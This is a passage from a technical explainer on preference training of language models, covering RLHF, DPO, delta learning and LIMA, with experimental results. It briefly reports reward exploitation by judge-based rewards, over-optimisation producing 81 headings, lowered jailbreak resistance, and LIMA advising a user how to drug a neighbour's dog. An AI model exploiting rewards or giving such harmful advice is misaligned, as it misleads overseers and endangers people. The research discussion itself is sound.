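The comparison between the methods was not quite fair, however. The fine-tuned models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written quickly and for free, while the others also benefited from thousands of hours of work by trained, paid labellers. In the same time, those labellers might have written excellent demonstrations for fine-tuning. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this and said that testing a model fine-tuned on such demonstrations would have cost too much.

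### The same labellers, two kinds of work

A year later, many of the same researchers ran the missing test in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). They trained models to summarize whole novels by summarizing short passages and then summarizing the summaries. For the passages, the same trained labellers wrote demonstrations and made comparisons, and the researchers used both to train a 6-billion-parameter model.

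With 10,000 labels in total, replacing half the demonstrations with comparisons made little difference. With about 20,000, a model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and about 10,000 comparisons produced significantly better summaries than one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. Extra demonstrations had begun to bring little improvement, while comparisons still helped.

Labellers also produced comparisons three times as fast as demonstrations. The 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons took about as long as 13,300 demonstrations would have, so the better model needed two-thirds as much of the labellers' time as the worse one. This experiment is much stronger evidence than the Reddit one that comparisons themselves help, though it covers one task and one size of model. It does not support leaving out demonstrations, since every model trained on comparisons had first learned from at least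 5,000 demonstrations.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to all kinds of requests from OpenAI's customers. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts and ranked answers to 33,000. Reinforcement learning then used another 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when it scored answers from a 175-billion-parameter model, because training a reward model that large could be unstable.

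In the best-known result, labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. GPT-3 did better when given a prompt designed to make it follow instructions, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

Those figures combine the effects of demonstrations and comparisons, since GPT-3 had been trained on neither. To separate the two effects, Ouyang and colleagues used the 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on the contractors' demonstrations as a baseline. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, the two collections of public tasks described earlier.

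| Model | Win rate against the demonstrations-only baseline |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 73.4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN's tasks | 29.8% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0's tasks | 26.8% |

The low figures for FLAN and T0 provide little evidence about the effect of training on comparisons, because those models lost to a baseline that had learned only from demonstrations. They probably lost because of the tasks they were trained on. Public datasets favour classification and questions with a known answer, which made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while 57% was open-ended writing and brainstorming. Training on comparisons raised the win rate against the baseline from 50%, which the baseline would score against itself, to 73.4%.

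The step has the same weakness as the Reddit result, because InstructGPT was trained using many more human judgements than the baseline. Most of the judges had also ranked the training answers. But labellers who had produced no training data had similar preferences, so the model had not merely learned one team's habits.

A single score per model only roughly predicts win rates. If each model had one Bradley–Terry score, the figures in the table would imply that InstructGPT beats the FLAN model 87% of the time, but it won 78% of direct comparisons. The formula is meant for answers to the same prompt, so an average over thousands of prompts need not follow it.

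### How large the step is now

These experiments used small fine-tuning datasets and models that are weak by today's standards. Developers of open models now often publish the model after each training stage, as Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) did in *Apertus 1.5*, so other researchers can measure the stages separately.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon fine-tuned a base model with 106 billion parameters on nine million examples. Six stages of reinforcement learning followed, on reasoning, coding, following instructions and using tools. RLHF came last because rewards based on a judge's opinion of open-ended answers are the easiest to exploit, and the researchers wanted to expose the model to them as briefly as possible.

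They measured the effect of RLHF with Arena-Hard, which reports how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a fixed opponent's. The win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The second gain is more than twice as large in percentage points, but going from 83% to 89% is harder than going from 39% to 45%, and on the Bradley–Terry scale the gains are similar, at 0.51 and 0.58. They would correspond to beating the previous version of the model about 62% and 64% of the time, compared with 73.4% for InstructGPT against its baseline.

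The judges and prompts differ, so the comparison with InstructGPT is loose. Rufus-Air's gain is also measured from a model that six stages of reinforcement learning had already improved, so the total gain since fine-tuning may be larger. Before RLHF, the model scored 83.1% on hard prompts, against 55.0% for the official chat version of the same base model, but 38.6% on creative writing, against 60.3%. Training on tasks with checkable answers had done little for creative writing, which no program can check. RLHF closed about two-thirds of the creative writing gap. On three tests of searching the web and answering difficult questions, it changed the scores by −0.1, −2.6 and 0.0 points.

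Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, isolated the step directly after fine-tuning. They took the same fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and trained each with DPO on five public sets of comparisons, keeping all other settings fixed. These are Llama's scores with the set that worked best, TuluDPO:

| Test | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
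| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 72.5 | 80.4 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 46.8 | 56.8 |
| Difficult mathematics (MATH) | 12.1 | 22.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| Average of 14 tests | 50.1 | 54.0 |

Qwen's average rose from 56.6 to 59.6. Llama's general knowledge score hardly changed, but its scores rose much more on tests that depend on which of several possible answers it gives. The mathematics score nearly doubled, which would make sense if the model could already produce some correct solutions but gave them too little probability. It may also have learned new methods from the preferred answers.

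The choice of comparisons mattered as much as the decision to use them. Training on a set that contained only code raised Llama's score on a programming test from 57.9 to 70.7, but lowered its score on a set of science questions from 55.0 to 45.1 and left its overall average unchanged. The labels were also doubtful. In four of the five sets, a separate reward model scored the rejected answer higher in 20% to 30% of pairs, though some of those will be the reward model's own mistakes.

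Two other reports also attribute sizeable gains to this stage. One of them, *EngGPT2* (2026), gives scores for a model before fine-tuning, after it, and after a further stage called APO, probably short for anchored preference optimization, a relative of DPO. On the 2026 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, the scores were 47, 53 and 70, so APO added almost three times as much as fine-tuning did. However, AIME has only 30 problems, so 17 points is about five problems.

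*Stick to What You Know* (2026) compared the factual accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct at its published training stages. The evidence supported a larger share of the model's claims after DPO than after fine-tuning, but the model also refused to answer more often. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then raised the share further. Yet a model fine-tuned from the same base on demonstrations rewritten to fit what it knew had a higher share than any of these stages, without any preference training.

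Training on comparisons sometimes adds almost nothing to fine-tuning. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Fine-tuning alone reached 89.87% accuracy, DPO alone 89.46%, and fine-tuning followed by DPO 90.05%, with one run of each. The main reason is probably that the task has only two possible answers, rather than that the model is tiny. Every demonstration of the right answer also identifies the wrong one, and making "yes" more likely necessarily makes "no" less likely. The comparison therefore adds no information, whereas it does for the tenant's request, which has countless possible answers.

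## Why comparisons can improve a model when demonstrations cannot

A judgement between two letters has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. A demonstration carries far more, such as 150 bits for a 150-token letter if the model gives each token a probability of one half. A comparison carries even less information when people disagree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time, and at that rate one labeller's choice provides only about 0.16 bits of information on another's. Yet in the experiment on summarizing novels, 10,000 comparisons helped more than 10,000 extra demonstrations.

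Counting bits exaggerates the difference. Most of the 150 bits specify choices the tenant does not care about, such as whether to write "returned" or "repaid", while the single bit in a comparison records which letter is better. Training on a comparison also uses the full text of both letters, and the judgement only determines which of them the model becomes more likely to write.

Even so, it is not obvious how a model could learn to write answers better than both of those in a pair. One proposed explanation is that the model can learn from a pair which changes improve an answer and take them further than the preferred answer does, whereas a demonstration only gives it an answer to imitate. Another is that judging an answer is easier to learn than writing one, which would also explain why RLHF often does better than DPO with the same comparisons.

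### A direction instead of a destination

Fine-tuning on a letter moves the model towards that letter, which makes the model worse if it already writes better ones. DPO moves the model along the difference between a preferred letter and a rejected one. Neither letter has to be as good as the model's own, as long as the change from the rejected letter to the preferred one is an improvement.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested this with UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers from many models that GPT-4 had scored. They removed all answers from models whose ratings in public votes were about the same as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's or higher. They then trained two Llama models, either by fine-tuning on the preferred answers that remained or by DPO on the pairs. The table gives average scores on eight tests.

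| Model | Before | Fine-tuned on the preferred answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

DPO improved the larger model by only 0.6 points. The 8.4-point gap between two ways of using the same preferred answers is more striking. The answers were weak, but GPT-4 had provided strong labels.

In another experiment, which used no judge, Geng and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter Llama models answer 50,000 prompts, then trained the larger model to prefer its own answers to the smaller model's. Its average rose from 63.9 to 64.3, although it had seen no answer better than those it already gave. Training it to prefer the smaller model's answers instead lowered the average to 63.2, and fine-tuning it on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. Differences this small could partly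 be noise, but all three are in the direction the explanation predicts.

The gains were larger for Tülu 3 8B, which had been through instruction fine-tuning but not preference training. Here the preferred answers came from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The researchers assumed that the larger model's answer was better, and GPT-4o's judgements matched this assumption in 80.5% of cases. DPO on these pairs raised the average score on 11 tests from 57.2 to 63.4. The official Tülu 3 comparisons, which relied on much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements, raised it to 63.0.

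Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 57.5, about the same as the model it helped to train. About a third of the gain came from one test, AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers. But the mathematics score also rose, from 31.2 to 42.6.

### A direction has no stopping point

To measure the effect of direction more exactly, Geng and colleagues used the number of bold headings in an answer, which a program can count. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write answers with a fixed number of headings, then trained the same model on those answers.

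| Training | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings reduced the number of headings it wrote, while training it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two increased the number almost fourteenfold. Pairs with equal numbers of headings left it nearly unchanged, so DPO does not add headings by itself. Imitation did not always reproduce the number in the demonstrations either, since a model trained on answers with nine headings wrote almost 25.

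In the published example, the trained model had turned nearly every word into a separate heading, for a total of 81, which nobody would want. The pairs contained evidence that three headings are better than two, but none about whether seven are better than six or eighty better than seven.

A calculation shows how a local preference can lead this far. Suppose the number of headings in the original model's answers follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with an average of 5.9. Suppose also that each extra heading adds the same amount s to an answer's score. With β = 1, the ideal preference-trained model multiplies the probability of an answer with n headings by e^(sn), which gives a new Poisson distribution with an average of 5.9 × e^s. If answers with three headings beat answers with two 93% of the time, s is 2.6 and the new average is about 80. In the experiment, three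 headings won every time, so the results put no upper limit on s. The calculation assumes that the eightieth heading adds as much to the score as the third, but the data provide no evidence for this.

Letters have the same problem. If annotators prefer a letter that cites the lease once to one that never cites it, training could produce letters that cite it in every sentence. An annotator who saw such a letter would reject it, so a developer can teach the model when to stop citing the lease by collecting new comparisons between the model's current answers.

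### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method of sorting inputs into two classes. The classifier is a list of weights θ, and it answers yes to an input x when the weighted sum θ·x is at least zero. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, a classifier's error rate is the angle between θ and the correct weights θ*, divided by 180°, so a classifier that is 80% accurate is 36° from θ*.

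Two teachers now label every input. Training makes the student more likely to give the better teacher's label and less likely to give the weaker teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two changes cancel. On average, the student moves in the direction

θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖

where c is the better teacher and r the weaker one. Because θ_c is at a smaller angle to θ* than θ_r is, this difference always points partly towards θ*, however poor both teachers are. The rest of it comes from the teachers' errors. At first these do harm only if they resemble the student's own errors, which is rare when there are many weights and the teachers' errors are random. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least nine in ten pairs of teachers improve the student once there are more than 2,000 weights.

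The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one. If the errors of the student and both teachers are unrelated, the student in this example can rise from 80% to only about 80.2%. Training for too long would bring it down towards 57%, which is below both teachers and is this model's equivalent of the 81 headings. But if the two teachers err in the same direction, most of their errors cancel in the subtraction, and the student can reach about 87%. This may be one reason pairs from the same model family work, since the larger and smaller models probably share many errors.

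### What else the difference contains

The subtraction cancels only what two models have in common. If the larger one also uses more bullet points, a student can learn to use bullet points instead of learning whatever makes the answers better. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how well such a habit predicts the label when all the pairs come from the same two models:

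accuracy = 1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2

Here p_c and p_r are the shares of the two models' answers that show the habit. If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, the rule "prefer bullet points" is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs does not help, because every new pair comes from the same two models. With many models, the model that uses more bullet points is sometimes preferred and sometimes rejected, so the habit is a weaker predictor of which answer is preferred.

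Curci and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on the same prompts with different answers. The original comparisons, which used many models and a judge, raised its average score by 4.80 points. Data from single pairs of models lowered it by an average of 0.14 points. They also trained six other models on answers from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. Three got worse, and the other three stayed the same or gained much less than from the original comparisons. Using more models to write the answers, still without a judge, recovered part of the difference for most of the models tested.

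These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who had matched the official comparisons for both Tülu 3 and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The two teams used different students and mostly different pairs of models, and the top Tülu result was the best of several runs with different random seeds. Neither study isolates the cause of the disagreement. Curci and colleagues report that the developers of Olmo 3 used both pairs labelled by model size and pairs labelled by a judge, and found that the two kinds complement each other.

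A larger model can also be worse than a smaller one in important ways. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 2.5 1.5B, meaning that specially written prompts more often get it to answer harmful requests. Training Tülu to prefer the larger model's answers lowered its average resistance on three jailbreak tests from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the official comparisons also lowered it, to 79.1, so the choice of models explains only part of the drop. To improve safety, the preferred answers would have to be safer than the rejected ones.

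Better answers do not always help either. Geng and colleagues compared 21 pairs of Qwen models and found that a wider gap in quality helped up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and then the gains levelled off. Training Tülu to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 14- or 32-billion-parameter models made it worse. Both answers in these pairs were much better than Tülu's own, and both became less likely during training. Lowering the probability of a rejected answer can therefore remove behaviour that the model should keep.

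### Tests on reasoning and search

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, repeated the basic experiment with worked solutions to mathematics problems. They used DPO to train Nemotron-8B on each of two sets of preference pairs. The first set favoured solutions by a weak model, s1-7B, over those by a weaker one, s1-3B, without any check that they were correct. The second used solutions by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 and favoured those checked as correct over incorrect ones. DPO on either set improved the model by a similar amount, even though fine-tuning on the s1-7B solutions made it worse and fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's made it better.

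Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the idea of a direction. They paired solutions from a single model, Nemotron-4B, in all four combinations of correct and incorrect, and trained Nemotron-8B on each combination. Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1% on mathematics before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards. Training it to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones worked best, but training it to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones also raised its score.

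Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the useful difference lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. Some of their other results support this. For example, training on the 5,000 pairs that differed most in how well each step followed from the last, as rated by a judge model, worked at least as well as training on all 16,500. But pairs of two correct solutions by one model also raised the score, even though they presumably had no consistent difference in quality, much like the pairs with three headings each. Part of the gain of one or two points therefore probably came from something other than a consistent difference in quality.

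In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether combining what a model learns from several pairs of other models improves it more than using one pair. They trained Qwen3-8B separately on pairs from different families, such as answers from Llama 3.2 3B preferred over answers from Llama 3.2 1B, and then merged the resulting weight changes. The best single source raised the average by 4.7 points on reasoning tests and 3.0 points on tests in which the model searches for information. Merging three sources for reasoning and four for search raised these gains to 6.8 and 7.3 points. Training on all the pairs at once did worse than the best single source. The sources therefore seem to contribute different improvements, but the gains depend on how they are combined.

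On the search tasks, DPO reduced the share of correctly formatted output from 97% to 83%. Sun and colleagues therefore switched to ORPO, which adds a fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer, and the share returned to 97%. Imitating the preferred answers of Qwen3-4B without comparisons left the model worse than before training. The demonstrations helped keep the format correct, but the improvement came from the comparisons.

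### When a reward model should make no difference

Comparisons give training a direction, toward the better answer and away from the worse one. This explains how DPO can succeed where imitation fails, but not why RLHF often does better than DPO. The reward model in RLHF learns only from the comparisons, and the answers the language model later writes add no new human judgements, so using a reward model can lose information about human preferences but cannot add any.

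Swamy and colleagues proved that both methods produce the same model under ideal conditions. The main condition is that reward models and language models are equally expressive, meaning that every possible set of scores is also the set of log-probabilities of some language model, and vice versa. The proof is easiest to follow without a reference model.

Direct training looks for the language model π̂ whose log-probabilities best predict people's choices. RLHF begins by looking for the reward model r̂ that best predicts the same choices. Both searches minimize the same loss over the same set of possible scores, so they find the same scores:

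r̂(y) = log π̂(y)

RLHF then trains the language model to maximize average reward plus entropy, where the entropy term replaces the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The solution gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r̂(y)). Since r̂(y) is log π̂(y), this probability is π̂(y), the same one that direct training gives. For example, if 73% of people prefer letter A to letter B, both methods make A 2.7 times as likely as B.

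The same holds for RLHF and DPO with a reference model, regardless of the amount of data, provided that the network can represent the ideal solution exactly. If RLHF does better in practice, at least one of the conditions must not hold.

### Why the model's own answers help anyway

Swamy and colleagues tested which condition fails, using summaries of Reddit posts and Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each reward model from the same fine-tuned model and on the same comparisons as DPO. In online DPO, the language model generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. Ordinary DPO, which they call offline, used the original pairs and the same settings, so only the training pairs differed.

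GPT-4o judged the results, and online DPO won by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points. Online DPO also improved models that had already been through offline DPO, without any new human judgements. The researchers then tested several explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training stays closer to the reference model | Use the same penalty for both | The gap remained |
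| Extra pairs make the best model easier to find | Nearly triple the training data with more posts | Almost no further gain |
| Reward models make better use of varied comparisons | Use only summaries by one model | Online training still improved the offline model |
| Reward models judge new summaries better | Compare them with the scores implied by DPO | They were better on both familiar and new summaries |

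The further possibility that a model's own answers are valuable in themselves does not explain where the extra information would come from. Swamy and colleagues claim only to have shown that these factors are not the full explanation, not to have ruled any of them out. The test with summaries by one model is less clear than the table suggests, because online training only matched offline DPO when it started from the fine-tuned model. Variety in the comparisons may therefore matter more than the researchers allow.

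The reward model and the DPO model began as the same network and learned from the same pairs, so a difference in starting network or training data cannot explain the finding that reward models judge better.

### Judging and writing

People can often recognize a good answer that they could not write. The tenant might struggle to write letter A but would have little trouble choosing it over letter B. Swamy and colleagues think something similar applies to neural networks. They compare the task to a maze. Someone can judge a route by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but they need to know the right turn at every junction to walk it.

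For a language model, each token is a junction. Suppose letters A and C share one opening, letters B and D share another, and A to D have their earlier scores of 2, 1, −1 and −3. The reward model only has to score the finished letters. The best language model, ignoring the reference model, gives the first opening a weight of e² + e⁻¹, or 7.8, and the second a weight of e¹ + e⁻³, or 2.8, so it chooses the first 74% of the time. That probability already accounts for every letter that could follow. DPO learns these token probabilities directly from the comparisons, so its task is harder.

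The explanation also assumes that neural networks learn simple rules from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to represent both. Under this assumption, the reward model learns a simple rule that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that score well under that rule. In effect, RLHF considers only language models that are optimal for some simple reward model, while DPO considers all language models. Equally expressive models can therefore give different results when data is limited, though the difference should disappear with unlimited data.

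Swamy and colleagues support this with an experiment in which a language model wrote several summaries of each post and reward models of different sizes picked the best. Reward models much smaller than the language model picked about as well as ones of the same size, and much larger ones picked no better. This suggests that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, since otherwise a model too small to write good summaries should also be worse at recognizing them. InstructGPT's reward model, which was far smaller than the largest model it scored, fits the same pattern.

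But larger reward models were more accurate in the experiments by Stiennon and colleagues. If accuracy does not improve with size, that could also mean that noisy labels limited all the reward models equally.

### Where judging is no easier

If the explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage wherever judging an answer is as hard as writing one. In one of two such cases that Swamy and colleagues tested, the model had to summarize each post in two words, which leaves almost no sequence of choices to plan. Online training then improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most.

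In the other case, the score was ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that takes word order into account. A model can judge a summary by this measure only if it knows the human reference summary, in which case it could write that summary itself. Online training did not improve the score, although another round of offline DPO improved it slightly.

Both results match the predictions, but each may have a simpler cause. Two-word summaries can vary less in quality. A reward model that cannot see the human summary may also predict ROUGE-L poorly, and training on inaccurate scores would not help whichever explanation is correct.

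People can find an answer as hard to judge as to write when it depends on facts they do not know. If a letter claims that local law entitles the tenant to double the deposit, the tenant has to look up the law to judge the claim, which is most of the work of writing the letter. Tenants who skip this step will tend to choose the letter that sounds most convincing. A reward model trained on their choices would learn to give higher scores to letters that sound convincing, even if judging letters is an easy task for the model.

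### A rival explanation for better reward models

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) agree that the scores implied by a DPO model are often less accurate than a separate reward model's. But they reject the explanation that the DPO model does worse because it must also learn to generate answers. They prove that a language model can learn to distinguish right answers from wrong ones while hardly getting better at producing right ones.

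DPO scores depend on how much an answer's probability has changed, not on how large it is. Suppose the correct answers to a problem have a combined probability of one in a billion. With β = 1, raising this twentyfold can put every correct answer's score about 3 points above every wrong one's, because ln 20 is about 3. The model would still write a correct answer only once in 50 million attempts.

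One experiment tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model could tell them apart in new networks 99.3% of the time but could not write a single valid route. A separate reward model told them apart 98.0% of the time.

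Razin and colleagues instead blame DPO's reliance on particular words. A DPO model scores an answer from the probabilities of its individual tokens, so training it to favour "please return my deposit" may do nothing for "kindly repay the money you are holding", and may even lower that sentence's score. A separate reward model scores an answer from an internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. In tests with six language models, separate reward models more often gave the more accurate scores when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, the DPO scores were about as accurate or better.

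This weakens the argument of Swamy and colleagues but does not refute it. Their claim is about how many comparisons a model needs and how good its answers become, while the test with Hamiltonian cycles measured only how accurately the model judged. The rival explanation may also account for one of their predicted failures. ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so a score that depends on exact words should suffer least under it, and a separate reward model would offer little advantage.

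Researchers could help decide between the two explanations by testing a task with long answers that are as hard to judge as to write, but whose exact wording does not matter. If online training still did better, the advantage could not come from judging being easier.

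## Whether preferences can be taught without comparisons

Some researchers doubt that a language model needs a separate preference stage. They argue that a base model already has nearly all the knowledge and skill of a good assistant, and can often tell good answers from bad ones. On this view, it only has to write the good ones more often, and training with the ordinary next-token loss may be enough if the developer chooses the text well. That text could be a few excellent examples, better pre-training data, or the best of the model's own answers. Comparisons would then be one fairly expensive tool among several.

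### A thousand good examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 demonstrations, about 750,000 tokens, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They wanted to test what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people.

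Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with several chatbots on 300 prompts.

| Opponent | LIMA's answer at least as good |
|---|---|
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% |

These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so people preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. That is still a strong result for 1,000 examples. But the models LIMA was compared with had different base models and different data, and Zhou and colleagues did not then train LIMA on comparisons, so the study doesn't show how much that training would have added.

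The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering the training answers for quality and style raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale. Using up to 16 times as many examples did not improve the score.

LIMA's weak point was reliability. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can often produce a weak answer. The training data included 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests. LIMA replied safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. One user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet at night, and LIMA recommended a drug and began explaining how to give it. Demonstrations work least well against rare, serious errors like this one, because the fine-tuning loss penalizes them only lightly.

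The researchers also used a good deal of human judgement. They wrote 200 of the answers themselves. From Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, they took highly rated questions and kept the top answer only if its net score was at least +10. They hand-picked stories from the most upvoted posts on a Reddit forum. They also chose the final version of LIMA by hand, using 50 other prompts, because its answers improved during training even as it got worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange answers.

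### Three examples in the prompt

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) presents URIAL, a method for prompting a base model without further training. It puts a short set of instructions and three example answers, 1,011 tokens in total, before every request. OpenAI's models graded the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, depth and safety. Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74 with this prompt, compared with 4.67 for Meta's chat version, which had been through RLHF. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 4.33 with the prompt, slightly below its chat version's 4.47.

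They also measured how much the chat model's word choices differ from the base model's. The 7-billion-parameter chat model wrote an answer, and at each position they checked how the base model ranked the token the chat model had chosen. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Many of the tokens that differed most were related to style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry".

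This makes the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model was given the chat model's text up to each position. If their first choices differ at 22.3% of positions, spread evenly, a base model writing alone would depart from the chat model's answer at about the fifth token. It would usually depart sooner, because the differences are concentrated near the start. A single token can also matter a great deal. When the tenant asks for a threatening letter, whether the reply starts with "sorry" may determine whether the threat gets written, and letter C differs from a correct letter only in its "90".

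Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested URIAL on more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). They used MT-Bench, in which each request has a follow-up and a judge model scores the answers out of 10.

| Model | Base model with URIAL | Developer's post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
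| Llama 3 70B | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

The gap was much wider for the other two models than for the first two, which come from the original URIAL study. Most of that wider gap came from follow-up requests, where GPT-4's base model scored 5.04 and its post-trained version scored 9.03. URIAL's examples contain no follow-ups, which probably explains part of the difference. Adding follow-ups to the examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the second request from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below its post-trained version's 7.73.

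The prompt also explains less of URIAL's performance than it seemed to. URIAL always chooses the most probable next token and penalizes repetition. With those settings and no examples, a Mistral base model scored 6.61 on the first request, compared with 7.00 with the full prompt.

Zhao and colleagues got their best results when a program searched for extra examples that raised the MT-Bench score. With three of these, Llama 3.1 8B's score on the first request rose from 6.95 to 7.81, not far below the post-trained version's 8.27. The search used the same test that measured the result, so 7.81 is somewhat inflated. It also chose the examples using the judge's scores, which are themselves preferences.

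### How much has to be added

In 2026, the superficial alignment hypothesis got a more exact form. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task T, given a model θ, as

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of changes to the weights. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers report the lengths of the shortest programs they found, which are upper bounds.

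One of these programs, only 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) long, raised Olmo 3 32B's accuracy on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) to 72.2%, whereas none of the base models tested exceeded 30% unaided. To reach the best score, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model needed about 625 kilobytes for mathematics and 3 megabytes for following precise instructions (IFEval). A smaller model, SmolLM3, needed about 6 gigabytes for mathematics. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought hardly any further gain (Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe this as less than a kilobyte, but it is about 1.25 kilobytes). Post-training had therefore already put most of the necessary information into the weights. Part of the effect may arise because both models had seen the training data for these two tests during post-training.

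There is also evidence that later training adds more than format. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 examples of a single task. The task-specific examples worked far better for mathematics and multi-step questions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond that any such claim has to specify a target score, because the last few points can require much more information than the first few.

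None of this tells a developer which answers to prefer. The definition of a task already includes a function that scores answers, which could be computed automatically in these experiments. "Be brief and don't flatter the user" and "Be thorough and compliment the user" are about equally short prompts, and a model may follow either one well. Program length also doesn't measure the work of finding the program. Even if a single bit is enough to switch a model from letters like B to letters like A, someone still has to know how to set that bit.

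### Judging the pre-training text

Base models reproduce bad text because pre-training trains them to predict it, so a developer could change the pre-training task. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used an automatic scorer to rate each segment of the training text, such as a sentence or a line of code, and put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it. The model then learned to predict the tagged text in the usual way. To generate text, a program supplies the "good" tag and the model continues from it.

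The loss is still maximum likelihood, but the tags avoid its main weakness. The earlier mixture had 60% mediocre, 30% wrong and 10% expert replies. If the scorer tags 90% of the expert replies and 5% of the others as good, a model that matches this data perfectly writes expert replies 67% of the time after a "good" tag, instead of 10%. The model can also learn language and facts from the poor replies without imitating them when it answers.

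In experiments with models of 124 million parameters, tagging reduced the average toxicity score of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Discarding the worst documents also worked well, but it reduced general ability more than tagging did in two of the three tasks (avoiding personal information and writing Python code in a standard style).

Introducing feedback early in pre-training helped. On personal information, where lower scores are better, tagging throughout pre-training scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when training used feedback only for the second half of the data and 0.0023 when it used feedback only for the last tenth. The models trained with tags from the start also resisted a program that searched for harmful prompts for longer, although the program kept finding worse prompts over ten rounds.

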